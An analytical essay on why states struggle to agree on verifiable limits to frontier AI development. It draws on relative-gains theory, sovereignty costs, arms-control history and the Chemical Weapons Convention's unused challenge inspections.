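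Watching researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over their work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few staff, so whistleblowers might not be much help in exposing it. It could also be small enough to escape a search for data centres.

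The three MIRI studies, all of which Scher took part in, describe the difficulties of inspections at length, even though the institute wants a halt and might be expected to make inspections sound easier than they are. Scher remains unsure how easily countries could check limits on research.

### When a misuse rule needs more access than a limit

A misuse rule meant to protect dangerous models properly can be more intrusive than a development limit. If states promise to stop terrorists from stealing such models or using them as customers, a single stolen copy could defeat the rule. Somebody therefore has to keep examining the security of every company that holds such a model, as its staff and software change, and has to know where all the copies are running. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that existing models are not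 doing dangerous work.

The same equipment could check compliance with both a cap on training and a rule against misuse. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that could use network devices and repeated computing to distinguish training from ordinary use and to confirm that a data centre runs only approved models for permitted purposes. If a foreign government demanded this level of proof that no customer was designing a pathogen, checking the misuse rule would be about as intrusive as checking the training cap.

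Suppose that states only promise to give notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing such a run in three months would take about 32,000 H100-class chips. Foreign intelligence services could probably find a site that large without an inspector entering the building, and their governments could ask why no notice had been sent. The evidence would be weak, since the accused government could say that the site was only serving customers, and a duty to give notice does not stop anyone from training anything. But checking this rule would require far less access than checking that model weights are seriously protected.

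Development limits do not always need more intrusive checks than misuse rules. The two differ more consistently in who can do the checking. A government that wants to keep a model from terrorists can send its own auditors into its own companies, and it gives up little by sharing their conclusions with other countries. Under a development limit, the government itself may be cheating, so a rival has much less reason to trust its auditors.

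The difference is smaller when a government is honest but careless. American officials might accept that Beijing wants to keep dangerous models from terrorists and still doubt that a particular Chinese company can do it. They would then want more evidence than a Chinese law against theft. The two countries could agree on a security standard and exchange audit results, or let a third country's experts do some of the tests.

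Sending American auditors to the Chinese company would be a poor solution, because China also has to protect its models from American spies, and an auditor who learns how a company guards its weights learns something about how to steal them. Each government will therefore probably want to audit its own companies and tell the other only whether they passed. The other government would mostly have to trust that report, as under Resolution 1540. A promise to stop companies from publishing dangerous open-weight models would be easier to check, because anyone with an internet connection could see when a state had broken it.

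## Fear of a rival's gains and the cost of lost autonomy

A government may turn away foreign inspectors because it wants to keep its secrets from everyone, or because it fears what one particular rival would do with them. Arguments against AI treaties often mix the two reasons. McBride and Thierer warn that if the United States accepts limits, other countries will "catch up or potentially even race ahead". This warning concerns relative gains, meaning how much a state gains or loses compared with a rival. Their objections about free speech and access to code concern sovereignty costs, which the United States would bear even if no rival gained anything.

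Treaty drafters would need different terms to address a state's fear of a rival's gains and its loss of autonomy. Less intrusive inspections would reduce the loss of autonomy but would not reassure a state that expects to lose its lead in AI. Terms that protected its lead might reassure it, but it would still have to admit inspectors.

### Grieco's formula and its critics

The political scientist Joseph Grieco turned the fear of a rival's gains into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco was defending realism, a school of thought that explains world politics by the lack of any authority above states. Since nobody can make states keep their promises, each has to worry that today's partner will use its gains against it later. Grieco therefore thought that states care more about not falling behind than about how much they gain, and wrote a state's satisfaction with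 an agreement as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to gaps between the two. The state's satisfaction, U, is lower than V if the partner gains more and higher than V if the state does. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula leaves more room for cooperation than Grieco intended. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 from an agreement and its partner 60. Grieco's general argument implies that the state should refuse. But if k is 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should narrowly accept. It would refuse only if k exceeded 25/35, or about 0.71.

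Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what would happen without the agreement. A state may hate to see an ally gain more from an alliance than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more, partly because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on another. Relative gains also matter less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

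Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states worry about gaps in gains because of the constraints they face, and need not care about rank for its own sake. On this view k, a state's sensitivity to those gaps, should change with the state's situation, rising when a rival could easily turn an advantage into a successful attack and falling when it couldn't.

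In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other sources of states' sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof, which did not rely on the disputed assumptions, that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows.

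Snidal, Grieco and Powell disagree less when their arguments are applied to AI. A misuse rule would involve nearly every state, so Snidal would expect relative gains to matter little. A development limit would mainly be a bargain between the United States and China, and Snidal and Grieco agree that relative gains matter between two states. Powell's condition may hold too. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states usually deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate, but a single violation involving transformative AI might give the violator enough power to make retaliation impossible. A government that believes this will worry a great deal about a rival gaining more than it does.

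### Autonomy as a cost in itself

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard account of sovereignty costs in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). These costs are fairly low when a state promises to act a certain way in particular circumstances. They are higher when it lets an outside body make important decisions, and higher still when an agreement interferes with the state's relations with its own citizens or territory. Abbott and Snidal expected them to be especially high in matters of national security. States often limit these costs by choosing "soft law", such as vague or non-binding commitments.

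Development limits could fall almost anywhere on this scale. A promise to give notice of large training runs is near the bottom. Letting an international body halt a project is much higher, and a ban on publishing research would restrict what citizens may say. A state would dislike the last two even if its rivals accepted the same terms.

### Why reassuring inspections can be dangerous

Giving up secrecy has been especially risky for states. Two rivals in an arms race could save money by negotiating the outcome that the race would have produced, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the refusal, because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

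In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- The first state must be open enough that the second would probably catch it cheating.
- It must not be so open that the second would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

If the least openness that meets the first requirement is more than the second allows, no agreement is possible.

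It follows that if inspections revealed only violations, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government that values superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, and an agreement could preserve its lead at a lower cost than a race. This challenges the relative gains account and implies that the real obstacle is the danger that inspections would reveal more than violations.

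The historical cases support this argument fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore could not be sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be certain that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission.

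The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles only after both had come to believe that what inspectors might learn posed fairly little risk.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended this reasoning to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely armies and economies use it. States have reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Inspectors would need to look inside an AI system to find out whether it was military, and they would probably learn about many other weapons and products in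 the process.

Civilian and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart, as with AI, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants. They raised no security fears beyond the civil nuclear programme, and saw that inspections would also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

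The forecast for AI is less convincing for a cap on all large training runs, because the cap would cover both military and civilian projects and inspectors would not have to separate them. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the related point that a ban on an easily identified class of computing is easier to check than a rule that sorts good uses from bad. But inspectors would still have to tell training from other work, and their access to the building could still expose secrets.

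### A worked example

A calculation shows how the two obstacles combine. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose one state leads another in AI, and each payoff is the difference from what would happen without an agreement, as Lieshout recommends.

A misuse rule gives each state a net gain of 3. There is no gap between their gains, so U is 3 for any value of k.

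A development limit averts a disaster worth 6 to each state. It costs the leader 4 in lost progress and the follower 1, and inspections cost each of them 2. The leader's own payoff is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, and the follower's is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. If k is 0.5, the leader's satisfaction is

U = 0 − 0.5 × (3 − 0) = −1.5

so it refuses, even though the limit would leave it no worse off in its own terms. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

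| Agreement | k | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leader's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rule | Any | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Development limit | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Limit without inspection costs | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Limit when the leader ignores gaps | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit that averts a disaster worth 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 2.5 |

The leader would accept the limit if inspections imposed no burden. Removing only its fear of the follower would leave it indifferent, because the lost progress and the inspections together cancel the limit's whole benefit. With these numbers, neither the inspections nor the fear would produce a clear refusal alone, so an outsider who saw the leader refuse could not tell which was responsible. In general, the leader accepts only if avoiding the disaster is worth more than 4 + 2 + 3k to it, which is 7.5 when k is 0.5.

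The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. Suppose the leader has more secrets to lose, so that it loses 3 from inspections and the follower loses only 1. The total loss is the same as before, but the leader's U falls from −1.5 to −3.5, because its own loss is larger and the gap widens. Such unequal losses may well be realistic, since a follower's inspectors could bring home techniques that help their country catch up.

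A misuse rule can also fail this way if its burden falls unevenly. If strict rules on open-weight models gave the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of only 1, China's U at k = 0.5 would be 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and it would have no reason to sign.

Compensation can make up for a relative loss if the follower has something to offer, but not for a sovereignty cost large enough to eliminate the states' joint gain. Under the original limit, the states together gain 3. If the follower gives the leader half of this, each has 1.5, the gap disappears and the leader accepts at any value of k. But if inspections cost each side 4 instead of 2, the two together lose 1, and no payment can make both better off.

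The United States and China could strike such a bargain. Their talks in New York in September 2026 covered AI, trade and rare earths, according to Curi and Caputo, but there is no sign that either side offered to trade one for another. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any offer would persuade a country with a large lead to accept limits. They think limits may be easiest to agree on before any country has pulled far ahead or built capabilities it wants to hide.

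### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

If relative gains are the main obstacle, the leading country should object more than the follower and talk mostly about its rival. If sovereignty costs are the main obstacle, both countries should object, whoever is ahead, and complain about foreign inspectors, outside authority and exposed secrets. They should be fairly relaxed about limits that involve none of these.

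American statements mostly express fear of a rival's gains. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked this risk above safety and job losses, and argued that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He later added that slowing down would help China catch up (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks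 With China*, 2026).

These remarks are weaker evidence than they look. Amodei was asking companies to slow down, and if only American companies did so, China would gain. A leader who would accept a limit binding both countries could still object to that. Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A government that expects no disaster has no reason to accept a limit, however little it fears its rival. In the worked example, the 6 would then be close to zero.

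Nobody had offered American officials a treaty with inspections, so their lack of complaints about inspectors doesn't show that they would welcome them. The American refusal of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 is better evidence of whether they would, since no rival was close to overtaking the United States at the time.

China's statements don't fully match either description. As the country behind in AI, it would be expected to welcome a limit that lets it catch up. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping said that China and the United States should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). But ten days earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had responded to the American executives by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua,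 *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development and did not endorse a slowdown.

Beijing may have distrusted a proposal from the companies that Chinese developers are trying to catch. It may also have expected a limit to freeze the gap. A cap set at a level only the leader has reached would let the follower catch up, but an immediate halt would preserve the leader's advantage. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If China takes the same view of AI, fear of relative loss could make both countries refuse a halt, since the United States might worry about China catching up in secret and China might worry about staying behind permanently.

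The statements of 2026 are good evidence that relative gains weigh heavily in Washington, but poor evidence of how much either capital worries about losing sovereignty. The notification system for AI incidents that Bessent proposed in September would have given a rival little advantage and required little loss of sovereignty, so its appeal to Washington does not help to distinguish the effects of the two concerns.

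### Have great powers ever given up something this valuable?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found that major powers have never clearly restricted the development of a powerful military technology without a substitute. They explain why the best-known apparent exceptions do not count.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons had already surpassed. British analysts thought biological weapons added a "negligible" deterrent next to the hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical. The last two treaties also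 mainly restricted deployment, which is easier to observe and reverse than development.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest the great powers have come to a counterexample. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that each signatory could have. These ships were central to naval power, and although the signatories could still build cruisers and submarines, nobody thought a submarine could fully replace a battleship. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, so the treaty also shows that states of unequal power can agree to unequal limits.

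Emery-Xu and colleagues could fairly answer that the treaty limited only the number and size of ships, leaving navies free to develop other weapons. Japan also abandoned the system in the 1930s. Still, the case suggests a less pessimistic rule than theirs, which is that great powers have limited weapons they valued when they could check compliance from outside and the terms reflected their relative strength.

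The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 conflicts with Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that great powers do not accept invasive monitoring. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each other's inspectors verify it. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the inspections were highly intrusive, and the two sides limited their exposure by ending the inspections after a set period. The treaty does fit the finding about substitutes, because both countries kept other missiles that could do much the same job.

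Hostility doesn't rule out such agreements either. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible. The 1987 treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

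Another weakness of the finding is that it is hard to refute. After states give up a technology, historians can usually argue that it was not very useful, partly because nobody went on to develop it. Few technologies are as important as the ones Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, and a rule based largely on one technology isn't very reliable. The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit their deployed warheads, but only when another warhead added little to either side's security. Further progress in AI shows no sign of becoming worth so little.

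The finding is therefore good reason to expect that limiting development will be difficult, but weaker reason to think it impossible. The biological case is also somewhat encouraging, because states gave up those weapons partly for fear of harming themselves. AI has no ready substitute, but a system that escaped its developer's control would pose the same risk to the state that built it.

### If nobody can win

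The main counterargument to the relative gains account is that the country that finishes first wins nothing if the race ends in loss of control. Escaped AI would then resemble the common enemy in Lieshout's example, and each state should accept a limit even if the other gains more from it. The prisoner's dilemma would also disappear, because a state would no longer do better by racing while the other held back. Snidal's analysis implies that relative gains matter much less in such cases.

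The argument is sound if governments believe its premise, and the worked example shows how strongly they would have to believe it. Suppose that loss of control would do 100 units of harm to each state. Averting a 6% chance of it is worth 6, which is too little for the leader to accept when k is 0.5. At 7.5% the leader is indifferent, and at 10% it accepts with a U of 2.5. A modest change in a very uncertain estimate can therefore change the leader's decision.

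Both governments have to make the change. If the follower puts the chance at 10% and the leader at 2%, the follower will propose a limit that it sincerely values at 7. The leader will think the same limit leaves it worse off by 4, and its U will be −5.5. The leader may well conclude that the follower invented the danger to slow it down. Even if both governments were privately alarmed, each would need to know that the other was. A state that thinks the danger is small has good reason to cheat, so its partner will demand more inspections, which brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

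A government that fears AI may still reject a limit because it thinks it had better develop the technology first. Trump suggested that winning the race would help to address the risks, and McBride and Thierer think global AI safety depends on American leadership. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue more carefully that a developer far ahead of everyone else has less need to cut corners, whereas a cap might keep several competitors level and tempt one of them to cheat. A government that reasons this way will value the lead more if it thinks the danger is greater. Fear of AI would persuade governments to accept a limit only if each believed that its own AI could escape and that being ahead would not prevent it.

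Neither government was saying this in September 2026. Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Xi's remark about human control came closer, but it committed China to nothing. Xinhua also changed the subject of the warnings, reporting that Amodei had spoken amid fears of misuse and leaving out loss of control.

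Further warnings from AI companies may not change this, since both governments have reasons to doubt the companies' motives. Garekar expects neither major legislation nor global cooperation before a serious incident. But an incident would bring the two governments together only if they agreed on its cause. If Washington blamed careless Chinese engineers, or Beijing blamed careless American ones, each might decide that it needed to stay ahead of the other.

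## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that states accept rules against terrorists more readily than limits on themselves. Its 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, have given up a whole class of weapons and agreed to admit foreign inspectors to any site on their territory where another member suspects a violation. The treaty gives them no right to refuse. Great powers can therefore agree to a rule that both binds them and opens them to inspection.

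The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has implemented the convention since it took effect on 29 April 1997. Its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that by August 2025 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. By August 2025 inspectors had made 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 inspections of the chemical industry, or about 300 a year in total.

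Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention were mostly routine visits to sites that governments had declared themselves. A government that wanted to cheat would leave its secret plant off the list. The drafters therefore included challenge inspections, which let a treaty party that suspects another of a violation name a site to be inspected at short notice.

### From the request to the report

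Article IX of the convention, which appears in the US government's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, creates the right to a challenge inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex, in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. For a site that the state has not declared, it runs as follows:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Request | A member names the state, the kind of site and the suspected violation, and gives its evidence |
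| Up to 12 hours after the request | The Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW's Director-General tells the state which site the inspectors want to see |
| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive at an airport or other point of entry |
| Hour 12 | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The state must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
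| Hour 36 | The state must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| Hour 108 | The state must have let them inside |
| Up to 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the inspectors return | They submit a preliminary report |
| 30 days after the inspection | They submit the final report |

The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, but only by a three-quarters majority of all its members (31 votes). Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by abstaining. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty would let either the United States or China block an inspection alone.

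The inspected state cannot stop the inspection, but it can delay it. If it objects to the requested perimeter, it can propose a wider one that contains it. The two sides then have 72 hours at the site to agree, after which the state's version stands. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical case and noted that a wider perimeter keeps inspectors away from sensitive buildings and gives a cheating state more places to hide things.

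While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing trucks and take samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. In one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left a chemical plant at a change of shift, and the inspectors could concentrate only on the large trucks and tankers, so somebody could have driven away with incriminating documents.

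A state can have five days, including the 12 hours' notice, between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. That is plenty of time to clean a small laboratory, but too little to dismantle a large nerve agent factory without leaving traces. The state has much less time at declared chemical plants, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and get inside after a briefing of no more than three hours.

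The final report covers what the inspectors found and how much access they had. It goes to every member state, so a state that severely restricted access would at least have to explain why. The Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so.

### Managed access

Part X requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access". The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only one inspector into a room. It can ask inspectors to choose some of the rooms at random, and it can limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. Whenever it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

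Britain held trial inspections at its own government sites. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that the British had found no building so sensitive that they had to keep inspectors out completely, and that a host who was too helpful made inspectors suspicious. Several other countries also held trial inspections, including Pakistan, despite its hostility to nuclear inspections.

Managed access can greatly limit what inspectors see. In the workshop's hypothetical case, the state let them into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room had held the evidence, they would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it. Some participants thought the inspectors should have refused, because random choice works best with a row of identical bunkers.

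The software that protects secrets during chemical analysis causes a similar problem. At its strictest setting, it shows only whether a sample contains one of the most dangerous listed chemicals, without naming it. It doesn't report unlisted chemicals at any setting. A state that had invented a new nerve agent would therefore pass the on-site test, and inspectors would have to send the sample to an outside laboratory to detect the agent.

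### How the rule was won

The United States first proposed such inspections in April 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush took a draft treaty to Geneva that became known for inspections "anywhere, anytime". The draft initially applied to sites that governments owned or controlled, which covered nearly everything in the Soviet Union but left out most American companies. Many in Washington expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and it did for three years.

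In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American military and intelligence agencies then had to consider what inspectors sent at Soviet request might see at their secret sites. In July 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed a weaker version that gave the inspected state more time and more control over access. The final text of 1992 fell between that proposal and the earlier American position.

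This history supports the asymmetry claim more than the treaty's text does. American officials favored unlimited inspections while they expected the Soviet Union to reject them, but became less keen once it agreed. They still accepted a compromise instead of abandoning the negotiations, in large part because of managed access. The trial inspections gave officials evidence that they could protect a secret aircraft or code room and still show that the site was not a poison gas plant.

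The chemical industry helped too. Its representatives endorsed a ban at a 1989 conference in Canberra, and companies opened plants for trial inspections and advised negotiators on protecting trade secrets. The companies didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they already faced export controls on its ingredients. The convention also forbids members to trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, which gave American companies a commercial reason to want the United States to join.

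Above all, the great powers no longer needed the weapons much. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, though more slowly, and wind makes gas unpredictable. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1985, years before the treaty, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and destroy most of their chemical weapons. In 1991 President Bush gave up the right to use chemical weapons even in retaliation.

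The case therefore fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that great powers give up weapons they have substitutes for. The list of countries outside the convention also fits. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. North Korea and Egypt may well value chemical weapons more than a superpower does, and Israel has had hostile neighbours with chemical weapons.

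### What the United States kept back

The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition bars sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty allows the President to deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security.

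The second provision contradicts Article IX. The convention lets a state protect sensitive things during an inspection but not refuse the inspection, and it forbids reservations to its articles. A President who used the power would break the treaty while acting lawfully under US law. No President has had to decide whether to use it, because no state has requested a challenge inspection in the United States.

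The rule on samples matters most when inspectors encounter a new chemical that their equipment can't report. They would then have to rely on a laboratory inside the country under suspicion. The United States has OPCW-approved laboratories, but an accuser that already distrusted the US government would be unlikely to accept their results.

American practice was also defensive in smaller ways. Tucker records that the Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, although others disputed this. Hosts of practice inspections at American military sites tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible. Officials would need a separate criminal warrant for each private owner who refused entry. Part X allows for constitutional rules on searches, so the warrants are easier to defend than the President's veto.

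The country that had asked for inspections anywhere and at any time ended up with a law that let it refuse them. It did this even though it was already destroying its chemical weapons and no rival was close to it in power. The secrets it wanted to protect were mostly unrelated to chemical weapons.

### No requests since 1997

No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* confirmed this in July 2025, and the organisation repeated it that October. In February 2026, Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* described the mechanism as never used, and no request has come to light since.

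By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker gives several reasons for holding back. A request may reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused may respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Inspectors may also find nothing. They could report only that they had found no evidence at one site, but the accused would call it proof of innocence.

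Syria seems at first the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that all of the declared stockpile had been destroyed. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It documented many later uses of chemical weapons and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible. It now says the former government continually tried to mislead it.

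*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have asked for an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. A request would have been legally safer, but the inspection might not have revealed much. A September 2013 decision had already given inspectors unusual powers to visit sites in Syria that other members identified as part of the weapons programme. In 2017 they had visited the Barzah research centre, which the strikes later targeted, and had seen nothing that broke the convention.

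Broader formal access rights would not have helped much when nobody knew where to look, because a challenge request has to specify a site, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second. Other countries learned more after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors in. In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

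Other members have also chosen gentler methods than a challenge inspection in disputes with Russia. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, Russia and the OPCW discussed a visit but could not agree on its terms. In October 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia. The Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* reports that Russia answered before the ten-day deadline with questions of its own and more than 230 pages of mostly official correspondence.

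Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs. On 5 March 2026 they asked the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from Russia. Russia replied eight days later. France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows, but none of the five countries asked for an inspection.

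Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an inspection would probably have achieved little. The poison could have come from an ordinary laboratory, and its operators could have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. Even a clear finding against Russia would have led to few penalties, because only the Security Council can impose binding measures and Russia has a veto there. The accusing states therefore had little to gain from requesting an inspection that could fail.

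Members also have less confrontational options. Since about 2015 the OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom to look into the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. A government that believes it is the victim can invite the experts, so they don't have to enter the country against its will. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли* that Russia, which regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, was hoping for a visit by OPCW experts in 2027.

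The first challenge inspection could be difficult to carry out after so many years without one. In July 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. Tucker's workshop assumed that a challenge inspection of a large site would take 30 inspectors, and the OPCW is short of money. In November 2026 it lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It might have to pause its work in Syria.

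The threat of an inspection may still have stopped some governments from cheating, though nobody can observe violations that didn't happen. But it did not deter Syria, and each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile. In 2002 some officials already feared that the right to request an inspection would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon.

### How AI compares

| | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI | Compared with chemical weapons, a limit on AI would be |
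|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest for nuclear powers | High, with no ready substitute | Much harder to accept |
| Civilian value | Almost none for the most dangerous agents | Very high for the restricted models themselves | Much harder to accept |
| Visible traces | Residues in soil, waste and equipment | Large buildings and power lines, but records that people can delete | Easier to check for sites, harder for what they did |
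| Number of sites | Thousands of chemical plants | Few under a high cap on training, very many under a low one | Easier to check only if the cap is high |
| Secrets exposed | Mostly secrets about other things | The models and training methods themselves | Harder to accept |

A technology's civilian value may affect whether states accept limits on it as much as its military value does. The convention's strictest controls apply to toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, so the chemical industry lost almost nothing from them. A cap on AI training would forbid the models that developers most want to sell. The chemical industry's support helped bring about the convention, but the AI industry would probably oppose a cap.

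Managed access also suits a chemical plant much better than a data centre. An inspector looking for nerve agents doesn't need to see what is on the computers, so Part X lets the state log them off. In a data centre, the inspector would need to check what is on the computers, so hiding it to protect secrets would defeat the inspection. The equipment for checking a training run without exposing the model is not ready. The OPCW has little experience to offer, since in 2002 it did not recruit experts in examining computers.

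The exit checks would also fail, because they concentrate on vehicles, and someone could send a model over a cable or carry it out on a disk in a pocket. Deleting the records of a training run also takes far less time than cleaning a chemical reactor. Inspectors would therefore need records secured before the inspection began, whereas at a chemical site they may still find traces in the drains.

The five-day delay would do less harm under a high cap on training compute than under a low one. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 H100-class chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 108 hours, so a developer could finish a run that the strictest draft treaty forbids while the inspectors waited outside. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same site more than nine months, and the operator could not move 10,000 chips out past the inspectors unnoticed.

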